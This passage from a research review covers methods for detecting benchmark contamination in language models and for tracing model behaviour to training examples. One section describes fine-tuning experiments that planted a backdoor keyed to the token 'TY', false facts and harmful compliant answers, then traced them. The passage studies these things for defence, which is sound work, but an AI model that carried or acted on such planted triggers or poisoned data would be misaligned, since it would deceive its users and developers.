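The CoDeC paper also acknowledges that a high score does not prove that the dataset itself was in the corpus. In its experiments, a model trained on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC therefore seems to measure familiarity with a type of text. This is a serious limitation for benchmarks, because developers often train on a benchmark's official practice questions but keep its test questions out.

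### Newly written twin benchmarks

Another approach is to write a new benchmark that matches the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

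Most of the work went into making the new problems as hard as those in GSM8K. Writers produced 2,108 problems with the same mix of solution lengths as GSM8K. Reviewers discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer, and the team then removed others until the answers were similar in size to those in GSM8K. People who tried to identify one new problem mixed in with four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

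Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse. The best models of 2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models that gave higher probabilities to GSM8K's test questions also tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorisation was one cause. But even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

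This approach requires the least access of the four, since the auditor needs only the model's answers. It also measures how far the score is inflated, which is what evaluators care about most. But a small drop does not show that a model never saw the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that its developer had cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models have also learned to solve such problems, so memorising them adds little to the score.

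The method can also miss small drops in score. With about 1,200 problems in each set and scores near 80%, a gap of up to 3 points could easily be due to chance, and the real drop would have to be about 4 points for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in 2024, which leaves little room for a gap. A twin also has to stay private to remain useful, and writing one for dangerous capabilities would require specialist knowledge.

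### Differences in date and style

Many of the impressive results for membership inference came from flawed comparisons. To measure how well a test works, researchers need texts the model was trained on and texts it wasn't, and the easiest way to get both is to choose them by date. The WikiMIA benchmark takes the first group from before 2017 and the second from after 2023. A test can do well on it by picking up on newer names, events and phrasing, without detecting any memory of the training data. Researchers still use WikiMIA. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) evaluates a new method on it and one other benchmark.

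A simple "blind" test can expose the problem, using a classifier that has only the words of each text and no access to the model. If the classifier can tell seen from unseen texts, other tests may be using the same clues. Shihab and colleagues found that a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 on their early comparisons, where the seen and unseen texts came from different sources. When they split a single source at random, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54.

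OLMo-Detect is the most careful comparison so far. Shi and colleagues took seen and unseen texts from nine kinds of data spanning OLMo 2's pretraining, midtraining and post-training. They matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where available, on date and quality. A blind classifier could not distinguish the groups better than chance for any of the nine kinds.

They then ran 18 membership tests on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by one of the oldest and simplest methods, which compares a text's probability with how well ordinary file compression shrinks it. Min-K% got 0.66 and its more elaborate successor only 0.56. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves with the same spread, a test with an AUC of 0.68 that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of seen ones.

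Shi and colleagues also repeated the tests without matching the groups. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of one simple method by 0.29 and lowered that of another by 0.31. Comparing unmatched groups can therefore make a test look better or worse than it is.

The most encouraging result for detecting contamination is that the better methods had an average AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K problems, which people wrote as maths exercises, compared with 0.57 on mathematical web pages. Repetition does not seem to explain the gap, since the examples in some of the most detectable material appeared little more than once each. Benchmark questions may therefore be easier to detect than ordinary text, at least when they resemble GSM8K.

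The average AUC of the better methods rose from 0.61 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.68 at 13 billion, but only by another 0.01 at 32 billion. Frontier models are probably much larger still, but these results give no reason to expect ordinary text to be easier to detect in them.

### Adding up weak signals

A signal too weak to identify one text can still be useful when auditors add it up over a whole benchmark. Suppose that training on a benchmark raises the average score of its questions by 0.1 of the standard deviation across questions. For a single question, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than chance.

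The average over n questions is much less noisy, with a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed average has to be 1.645 standard errors above the average for unseen questions. To have an 80% chance of getting there, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. This gives:

0.1 × √n = 1.645 + 0.84, so n ≈ 620

This assumes the auditor already knows the average for unseen questions. If the auditor has to estimate it from a held-out set of the same size, both averages are noisy and the variance of their difference doubles. The auditor then needs about 1,240 questions in each group.

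An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that the model faintly memorized every question, or that it was trained on one question in ten and each of those shifted by a full standard deviation. Halving the share of questions it was trained on halves the average shift, so detecting the shift takes four times as many questions. A benchmark of 25 problems can reveal only average shifts of about half a standard deviation or more, even if the baseline is known perfectly.

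Shihab and colleagues tested the same formula on nine datasets that had passed a blind test and found it too optimistic. The sample sizes it produced were meant to give 80% power but gave between 1% and 74%, and were typically about 60% of the number of questions needed. In the cases they examined most closely, the formula had produced sample sizes of only 8 to 42 questions, and the bell-curve approximation is poor for samples that small. The error may be smaller at 620 questions, but auditors would do better to simulate the test they plan to run. When Shihab and colleagues did this, they got between 79% and 92% power in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth the simulation produced no recommended sample size.

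Pooling also makes any other difference between the two groups easier to detect. If the held-out questions are slightly harder, and that alone shifts the average by 0.1 standard deviations, then 1,240 questions per group will give an 80% chance of falsely detecting contamination, and a larger sample will raise that chance.

### Pooled tests on models with known training data

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) checked how often this matters in practice. They tested CoDeC and two pooled methods on models for which they knew whether each dataset had been used in training. LLM Dataset Inference, one of the pooled methods, combines several membership scores and compares the suspect texts with real held-out texts. The other, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses held-out texts written by a language model when no real ones exist.

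Only 201 of the 335 audits gave the right answer. The table shows the number of correct results for each method.

| Data and models | Real held-out texts | Generated held-out texts | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a pretraining corpus (Pythia) | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Maths, knowledge and reading benchmarks (OLMo 2) | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical exam questions (medical models) | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 |
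| Polish post-training data (PLLuM) | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 |
| All audits | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The first method did well on the Pythia models, where the held-out texts came from the same source as the training texts. Its only errors were four missed detections, all on web pages. It did much worse on OLMo 2, where the official test questions served as the held-out set for the practice questions. The OLMo 2 models had trained on the practice questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. The method gave a positive result for all three at every model size. Always answering "not trained on" would have been more accurate, with 15 out of 18 correct.

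The false alarms on OLMo 2 most likely occurred because a benchmark's practice and test questions differ slightly in difficulty or style. Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the method to commercial models with public weights, and it flagged most model families on some benchmarks. Given the false alarms on OLMo 2, those results are weak evidence of contamination.

The second method failed mainly for lack of data. The language model had only 2,000 texts to learn from, and a blind classifier could tell its imitations from real texts with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9. The method was right in 13 of 15 cases on OLMo 2, largely because 12 of the 15 involved no training and the method rarely reports any. When Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations from a generator trained on nearly the whole dataset, correct answers on the Pythia models rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few benchmarks have enough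 text to train such a generator.

CoDeC gave nearly identical scores to the training and test portions of the same dataset. On the Pythia models, it flagged all 32 cases as trained on, although only 16 were. This is consistent with its behavior on MMLU. A high CoDeC score therefore cannot show whether a developer trained on the practice questions or the test itself.

### Audits of commercial models

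Most of these methods do not work on frontier models that return only text. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared four methods that need only a model's answers. One hides a name in a passage and asks the model to fill it in, and another asks the model to pick the original passage from among paraphrases. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, and every method had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. They had to assume that the models had trained on the older texts, since the developers do not disclose their data.

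Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to this setting. Their method gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether the model produces the correct next token. It then repeats the request with similar documents from the same dataset placed in front. If the added documents turn right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse, the model has probably seen the dataset.

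Only about 10% of positions change when the context is added, so checking every token would waste most of the requests. Lau and colleagues instead check 16 positions per document, chosen from words that also appear in the added text, so auditing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests. Across 11 open models, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.952, close to CoDeC's 0.961 and far above the 0.56 to 0.73 of other text-only methods. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so differences in date may explain part of the result.

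The method did not work well on commercial models. It requires the model to continue a document from the exact point where the auditor stops. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead, and produced the expected token at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that the models had very probably seen scored about the same as material from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the 2026 material on any of the five models.

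Lau and colleagues suggest that capable models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that more examples change very little. If so, this method will become less sensitive as models improve. The method also depends on a feature that lets users write the beginning of the model's answer, and some providers have withdrawn it.

### Whether a test can prove training on a text

Lau and colleagues concede that text-only evidence cannot prove that a developer used particular data in training. A more general problem also affects evidence from token probabilities. To show that a result is not a false alarm, an auditor has to know how the model would have behaved if it had never seen the text. Outsiders cannot retrain a frontier model without the text, so they compare it with others the model has not seen. The comparison is valid only if the two groups differ in no other way, and a particular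 novel or news article may have no equivalent unseen text. Shihab and colleagues accept that outside auditors of closed models generally lack suitable comparison texts, which rules out their own method as well.

Auditors can sometimes create the comparison themselves. The ordering test does this by shuffling the benchmark, so it needs no unseen text. Benchmark authors could also plan ahead by writing two equivalent versions of each of 20 questions, tossing a coin to decide which to publish, and keeping the other secret. If a model later gave a higher probability to the published version of at least 16 of the 20, luck alone would produce that result about 0.6% of the time. The coin tosses ensure that the published versions don't differ systematically from the secret ones in any other way. Both versions must be written before publication, so this method can't help with existing benchmarks.

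Auditors can also get a guarantee about a group of questions without proving whether any one of them is contaminated. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) starts with texts that all the models being compared are known to have trained on. It then selects questions whose membership scores look different from those of the known texts. This keeps the expected share of contaminated questions in the selection below a chosen limit, such as 10%. In one test with that limit, the method kept 45% of the clean questions, while a simpler method with the same aim kept 9%. The guarantee holds only if the known training texts resemble the contaminated questions.

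Proof of what was in the training data matters most in a copyright case or an accusation against a developer. Someone who only wants to know whether a score is inflated does not need that proof and can use a twin benchmark instead. The argument is therefore much less damaging for safety testing than for lawsuits.

### SWE-bench Verified

The clearest case involving frontier models came from a developer, OpenAI, which released an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The benchmark is a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, and companies had long used it to compare their models' coding ability. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone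 has been competing on*. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Faulty tests and contamination probably make each other worse, because a model that remembers the published solution can pass by reproducing it, even where a correct solution of its own may fail.

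The audit does not show how much contamination raised any model's score, because it found only that models had seen "some" problems, not how many they solved from memory. A new set of problems from the same projects, written after the models' training cutoffs, would give a better estimate. The new problems would need working tests, because otherwise differences in test quality would also affect the comparison.

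### What a negative result means

When an auditor reports no evidence of contamination, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak to detect it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks contamination is 50% likely and uses a test with a 5% false-positive rate. A negative result lowers that probability to 17% if the test has 80% power, but only to 46% if it has 20% power.

Power also varies between benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues concluded that Google's Gemma 3 models had probably not trained on GSM8K's practice questions, because LLM Dataset Inference flagged the other model families but not Gemma. That inference is reasonable because the method had correctly detected GSM8K in all three OLMo 2 models. The same inference would be weak for MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, because the method missed the training questions in all seven medical models tested.

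Shihab and colleagues recommend reporting a negative result together with the strength of the signal, the number of questions and the outcome of a blind test. They also developed a way to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of benchmark questions a model has seen. The method would need between 3,500 and 79,000 questions per group to confirm that a model had seen 10% to 20% of a benchmark. In their experiments it never gave a figure above zero, so a zero is not evidence that a benchmark is clean.

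The pooling formula also gives the smallest share of seen questions that a test would probably detect. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and each question a model has seen shifts by half a standard deviation. With a known baseline, the test has 80% power only if the model has seen at least 22% of the benchmark, or about 110 questions. With a held-out set of another 500 questions instead, the figure rises to 31%, or about 160. An evaluator who finds nothing still can't rule out that the model has seen 100 of the questions.

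## Tracing model behaviour to training examples

A text can be in the training data and still have little effect on the model. Attribution estimates how differently the model would have behaved without that text. If a chatbot praises a terrorist attack, its developers would want to know which documents to remove before they train the next model.

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect directly, by training models with and without the example and comparing their loss on a query. The query is the output researchers want to explain, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to it. If removing the example raises the loss, the example had made the output more likely. Testing every training document used in *Deep Ignorance* this way would cost about $18 trillion, so most methods estimate the effect from a single trained model.

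### Influence functions

The best-known method for estimating a training example's effect on a model is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to study how single data points affect a result. Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

Suppose training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the gradients of the n examples cancel out. Deleting one example takes its gradient out of the sum, which leaves an average slope of −(1/n) times that gradient. The parameters then have to move until the slope is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the parameters change. With one parameter, the distance is the slope divided by the curvature. With many, the curvature is a matrix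 called the Hessian, and multiplying by its inverse takes the place of dividing:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) × inverse Hessian × gradient of the deleted example

Multiplying this by the gradient of the query's loss gives the predicted change in behaviour:

change in query loss ≈ (1/n) × query gradient · (inverse Hessian × gradient of the deleted example)

The formula can be tested on the mean of a list of numbers, which is the value θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)². The mean of 0, 0, 0 and 4 is 1. At θ = 1, the gradient θ − x for the 4 is −3 and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the 4 will change the mean by ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75. The true change is −1, because the mean of the three remaining zeros is 0.

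The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of all four numbers, and only three quarters of that curvature is left after the deletion. Dividing −0.75 by 0.75 gives the correct answer, −1. The error is negligible when researchers delete one number from a million, but not when they delete a large group. If they delete half the list, the formula predicts only half of the true change.

Estimating the change in loss from the change in parameters adds a second error. For a query of 0, the loss at θ = 1 is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.75, which would make it negative. That is impossible, and the actual fall is 0.5. The error arises because the formula extends a straight line from the starting point, while the true loss follows a curve.

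*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models violate the assumptions more seriously. Developers rarely train a model to a minimum. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the Hessian has no usable inverse. The standard fixes make it invertible, but then the formula no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out. That effect is also hard to measure, because two training runs on identical data produce different models, and the difference can easily be larger than the effect of one document.

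### Shortcuts for language models

The Hessian of a 6.9-billion-parameter model has about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take about 95 billion gigabytes, so every method for language models avoids computing it in full.

The simplest shortcut leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. This takes little compute, but without a correction for curvature, features that many documents share, such as common words and formatting, can outweigh the rare features that matter for the query.

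K-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian. It treats each layer separately and describes the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the values coming into the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this cuts the layer's Hessian from 280 trillion entries to 34 million. The approximation ignores interactions between layers and any dependence between a layer's inputs and its output gradients. Grosse and colleagues used a refined version, EK-FAC, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first work to apply influence functions to large language models.

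Projection compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient, a long list of numbers, by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list. Gradients that were similar before remain roughly similar afterwards. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) is built on this idea. In tests of an open software library, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compressed each layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers, a 4,096-fold reduction for the layer discussed above. The compression adds noise, so faint similarities disappear.

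Another family of methods tracks the model through training. TracIn, from 2020, adds up gradient similarities at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. More elaborate versions calculate how one example's effect on the model carries through every later update. These methods work even if the model hasn't reached a minimum, but they need saved checkpoints and usually treat the model as unchanged between them.

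*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested that last simplification on a 70-million-parameter model. The researchers measured how far each example moved the model towards its final parameters, once exactly and once from checkpoints. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 a little later and 0.95 near the end. Checkpoints are therefore least reliable for the early phase, when the model changes fastest.

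University groups rarely have to write their own attribution software, because Kronfluence, LogIX, Bergson and *dattri-LLM* are all open libraries for language models. On average, *dattri-LLM* processed 3.2 times as much data per second as its fastest competitor, and it ran on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 chips. But each benchmark run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and the training data for one *Deep Ignorance* model is about two million times larger. Academic groups can therefore now run attribution on large models, but not over whole pretraining corpora.

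### Two ways to check an attribution method

Early results on large models left it unclear what influence scores measure. Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages often resembled the query in wording more than in meaning. Chang and colleagues extended tracing to pretraining corpora in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), using a method called TrackStar that combines projected gradients with approximate curvature. Many of the passages with the most influence on a factual answer did not state the fact, and ordinary text search was better at finding passages that did.

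Whether this is a failure depends on how researchers judge the method. One measure is the linear datamodeling score, which captures how well a method predicts the results of retraining. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record how each model does on the query. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual results. Suppose examples A, B, C and D have attribution scores of 5, 2, 1 and −3. The sums for the subsets AB, AD and CD are then 7, 2 and −2. If the models trained on these subsets assign probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30% to the right answer, the two rankings match and the linear datamodeling score is 1.

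The other test is fact retrieval. Researchers take a fact, identify the training texts that support it, and check how many of those texts the method ranks near the top.

A method can predict the results of retraining well and still be bad at retrieving the documents that state a fact. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact and researchers retrain on random halves of the corpus. The chance that a given half contains none of the 50 is about one in 10¹⁵, so every retrained model will probably know the fact, and no single document makes much difference. A method that scores all 50 near zero would therefore predict the retraining results well but fail completely at retrieval. A text search would find all 50 without using the model.

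Conversely, a sentence that mentions Paris but not France may make a model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital. A method that attributes the answer to this sentence is right about the counterfactual effect but scores lower on retrieval.

The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of facts. No method was best at all three, and simple techniques that do not use attribution were sometimes good enough. The results also depended heavily on how the tests were designed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that text search did worse than attribution on this benchmark but better on two earlier ones. The three benchmarks differ in their corpora, queries and tasks, so it is unclear which difference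 is responsible.

### Grammar and facts in small models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on a case where they knew what the right answer should be. They chose a property of the training text, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on a copy without any sentence that had the property. If only the full model learned the construction, the removed sentences must have taught it. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the full model, ranked those sentences highly.

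The models were versions of GPT-2, an architecture from 2019, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Parsing software found the training sentences that contained each of four grammatical constructions. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally require a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). The largest model preferred the correct form of such sentences 86% of the time. Removing the relevant sentences from the training data cut this to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

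The researchers computed the influence of about 5 million training sentences on a correct test sentence, subtracted their influence on a matching incorrect one, and examined the ten sentences with the largest difference. With the best method for each construction, the share of these ten that contained the construction ranged from 30% for reflexives such as "himself" to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". Many of the others were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

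K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and plain gradient similarity did worst. The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It uses no gradients and runs on ordinary processors. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, tied with K-FAC on another construction, and did worse than K-FAC on the other two.

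Results for facts were worse. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, and on a model trained on Wikipedia the figure was 26%. With K-FAC on that model, 66% mentioned only one half. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, probably because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a name more weight when little other text surrounds it.

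But the sentences naming both halves of a fact are a doubtful target. The Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. After the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves, and many that mentioned only one, the retrained model still recalled about 400 of them. Either the filter missed some sentences, or the model can reach the answer from other evidence. The attribution test used only the 261 facts that the model lost, and even for those, the removed sentences may not be the whole explanation.

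The comparison with BM25 text search on facts is also unfair to BM25. Subtracting the score of a wrong sentence ("Paris is in Germany") from the score of a right one ("Paris is in France") cancels every word they share, so BM25 could match on little more than "France" and "Germany". It improved substantially when it could use the whole correct sentence.

All of this took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, or at most about $4,700 at the H100 rent used earlier. The researchers used only one random seed per model size, so it is unclear how much the rankings would change in a second run. Larger models also have the trouble with facts. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which supporting documents appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

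### Evidence that gets lost in long documents

Yu and colleagues invented facts that the model could learn only from their documents, which removed the uncertainty about sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about made-up functions that always return the same value and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They then varied one feature of the data at a time.

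The gradient-based methods did much worse when many documents described the same function. With 50 functions and one document about each, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, its top 50 included fewer than 10% of the right ones. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient-based methods never got above 35%. TRAK failed almost completely when the training data also included documents that copied the format of the question but were about something else. For the sorting rules, no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary.

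Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two ordinary design choices. One is averaging over all the tokens in a document when only a few state the fact. The other is the loss used to compute the gradients. If a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the standard loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. When a model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the alternative, so the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the score.

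Both problems are easy to fix. In one difficult setting, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together improved recall by between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

These large gains came on a benchmark built to expose the problem, so the researchers also tested the methods on an existing set of facts. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained. At the largest number of deletions, using log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds and counting only the top tokens increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Most of the benefit came from log-odds, since counting only the top tokens made a difference of at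 most six points in either direction. This is stronger evidence than the retrieval scores because it measures what attribution is supposed to predict, but it covers only one-token answers from models fine-tuned on a single task.

### Errors along the training path

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured a different weakness in methods that follow the training path. These methods assume that each training step moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, as in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Nearly all modern models instead use AdamW, which scales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example therefore also changes these averages, which changes the size of later steps.

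Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for this. They checked it by leaving an example out of one training step, repeating the rest of the run unchanged, and comparing the real change in loss with the estimate. The table gives the rank correlations between the two at the highest and lowest learning rates, which set the size of the training steps.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | Accounting for AdamW |
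|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for AdamW helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered about as much. The method uses a linear approximation at each step, and the error grows with the size of the step. Errors also accumulate over the training steps that follow an example, so estimates are worst for examples the model saw early. The pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance* has 119,209 steps and starts with a much higher learning rate than fine-tuning normally uses, so these methods would probably do poorly on documents from the first half of such a run.

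### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways developers could act on the training examples behind a behaviour, using four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the instruction-tuning data by its estimated influence on abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. One example that supposedly encouraged abstention paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with an answer explaining that a fictional character has none.

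The researchers took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and deleted it, doubled its weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the answers. They then retrained the model with the examples in the same order and compared the results with those for randomly chosen examples.

Influence functions are meant to predict the effects of deleting and upweighting training examples, but both changes had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Using other weights did not help. Rewriting the answers in these examples had large effects in the intended direction, usually much larger than rewriting random examples.

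Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table shows safety scores on two sets of harmful requests, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, where higher is safer. The model trained on unchanged data scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench. The "influence" columns cover examples that supposedly encouraged refusal.

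| Change to the examples | WildJailbreak, influence | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influence | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they do not support the predictions. Even with rewriting, random examples taught the model to comply about as well as the selected ones on WildJailbreak, though not on HarmBench.

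Rewriting answers as refusals also cut the score on XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting the same examples as compliance lowered the score to 0.252 as well, so excessive refusal, which Luo and colleagues give as the reason for the drop, cannot be the whole explanation.

The most likely reason deletion does so little is redundancy. If many other examples teach a model to refuse, it will still learn to refuse after a fortieth of the data is removed, while rewriting that data adds examples that contradict the rest. Influence scores would then be useful for finding examples related to a behaviour but poor at predicting the effect of removing them. A developer who hopes to remove a dangerous behaviour by deleting its sources needs that prediction.

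### Tracing harmful behaviour

The strongest claims for attribution in safety come from experiments with planted data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of bad examples. In one experiment, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, 5% of the examples contained a backdoor, in which the instruction began with the token "TY" and the answer had a different sentiment from usual. In the last, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a false fact, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver. The models learned all of these behaviours.

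Li and colleagues then took a bad output and ranked the training examples by similarity to it. Their method, RepT, represents each training example and the output by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of that state for the first token of the answer. It does not use parameter gradients. For Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful in the first experiment, and practically all were backdoored in the second. With a standard influence function, the figures were 5.6% and 5.3%, about the same as for random picks. RepT took 22 minutes, and the influence function took 20 hours.

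Li and colleagues compared RepT only with six gradient-based methods, not with a text search or a content classifier. The planted data look easy to find with either. Anyone who noticed that the odd behaviour followed "TY" could search the instructions for it, and a search for answers containing "Na" would probably find nearly every false example about silver. The researchers already had a classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful requests, and running it on the 5,000 training examples would probably have flagged most of the 250 planted ones. RepT may still be useful when nobody knows what to search for, but near-perfect precision on these datasets doesn't show that.

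RepT also measures only how closely a training example resembles an output. A harmful example will probably resemble a harmful output even if the model would have produced that output without it. Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining would better test whether they caused the output.

Attribution has a clearer advantage for behaviours with no characteristic vocabulary. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on about 1.5 million words of literature. To trace a generated passage, they slightly adjusted one copy of the model to make the passage more likely and another to make it less likely, then looked for the training texts whose loss differed most between the two copies.

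The researchers tested each method by training the model for one more step on the texts it had picked and measuring how much the probability of the passage changed. With ten texts from Wikipedia, the average change was 78% for their method, 57% for BM25 and 9% for random texts. With a single text, BM25 scored higher, at 159% against 134%. For literary style, the change with ten texts was 355% for their method and 103% for BM25, but random texts also produced a 50% change. This score counts changes in either direction, so it does not show that the texts made the passage more likely. Retraining without the selected texts supported their method, although the researchers could do this for only four passages.

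For a more realistic task, *IF-Guide* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study.

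The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common words or from isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens and suppressed only the most suspicious 2% during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. The same selection worked in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that most of the evidence comes from a few tokens. Rathi and Radford also filter single tokens, but they choose them with an ordinary classifier, which takes much less compute than tracing.

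### Attribution as a guide to pretraining

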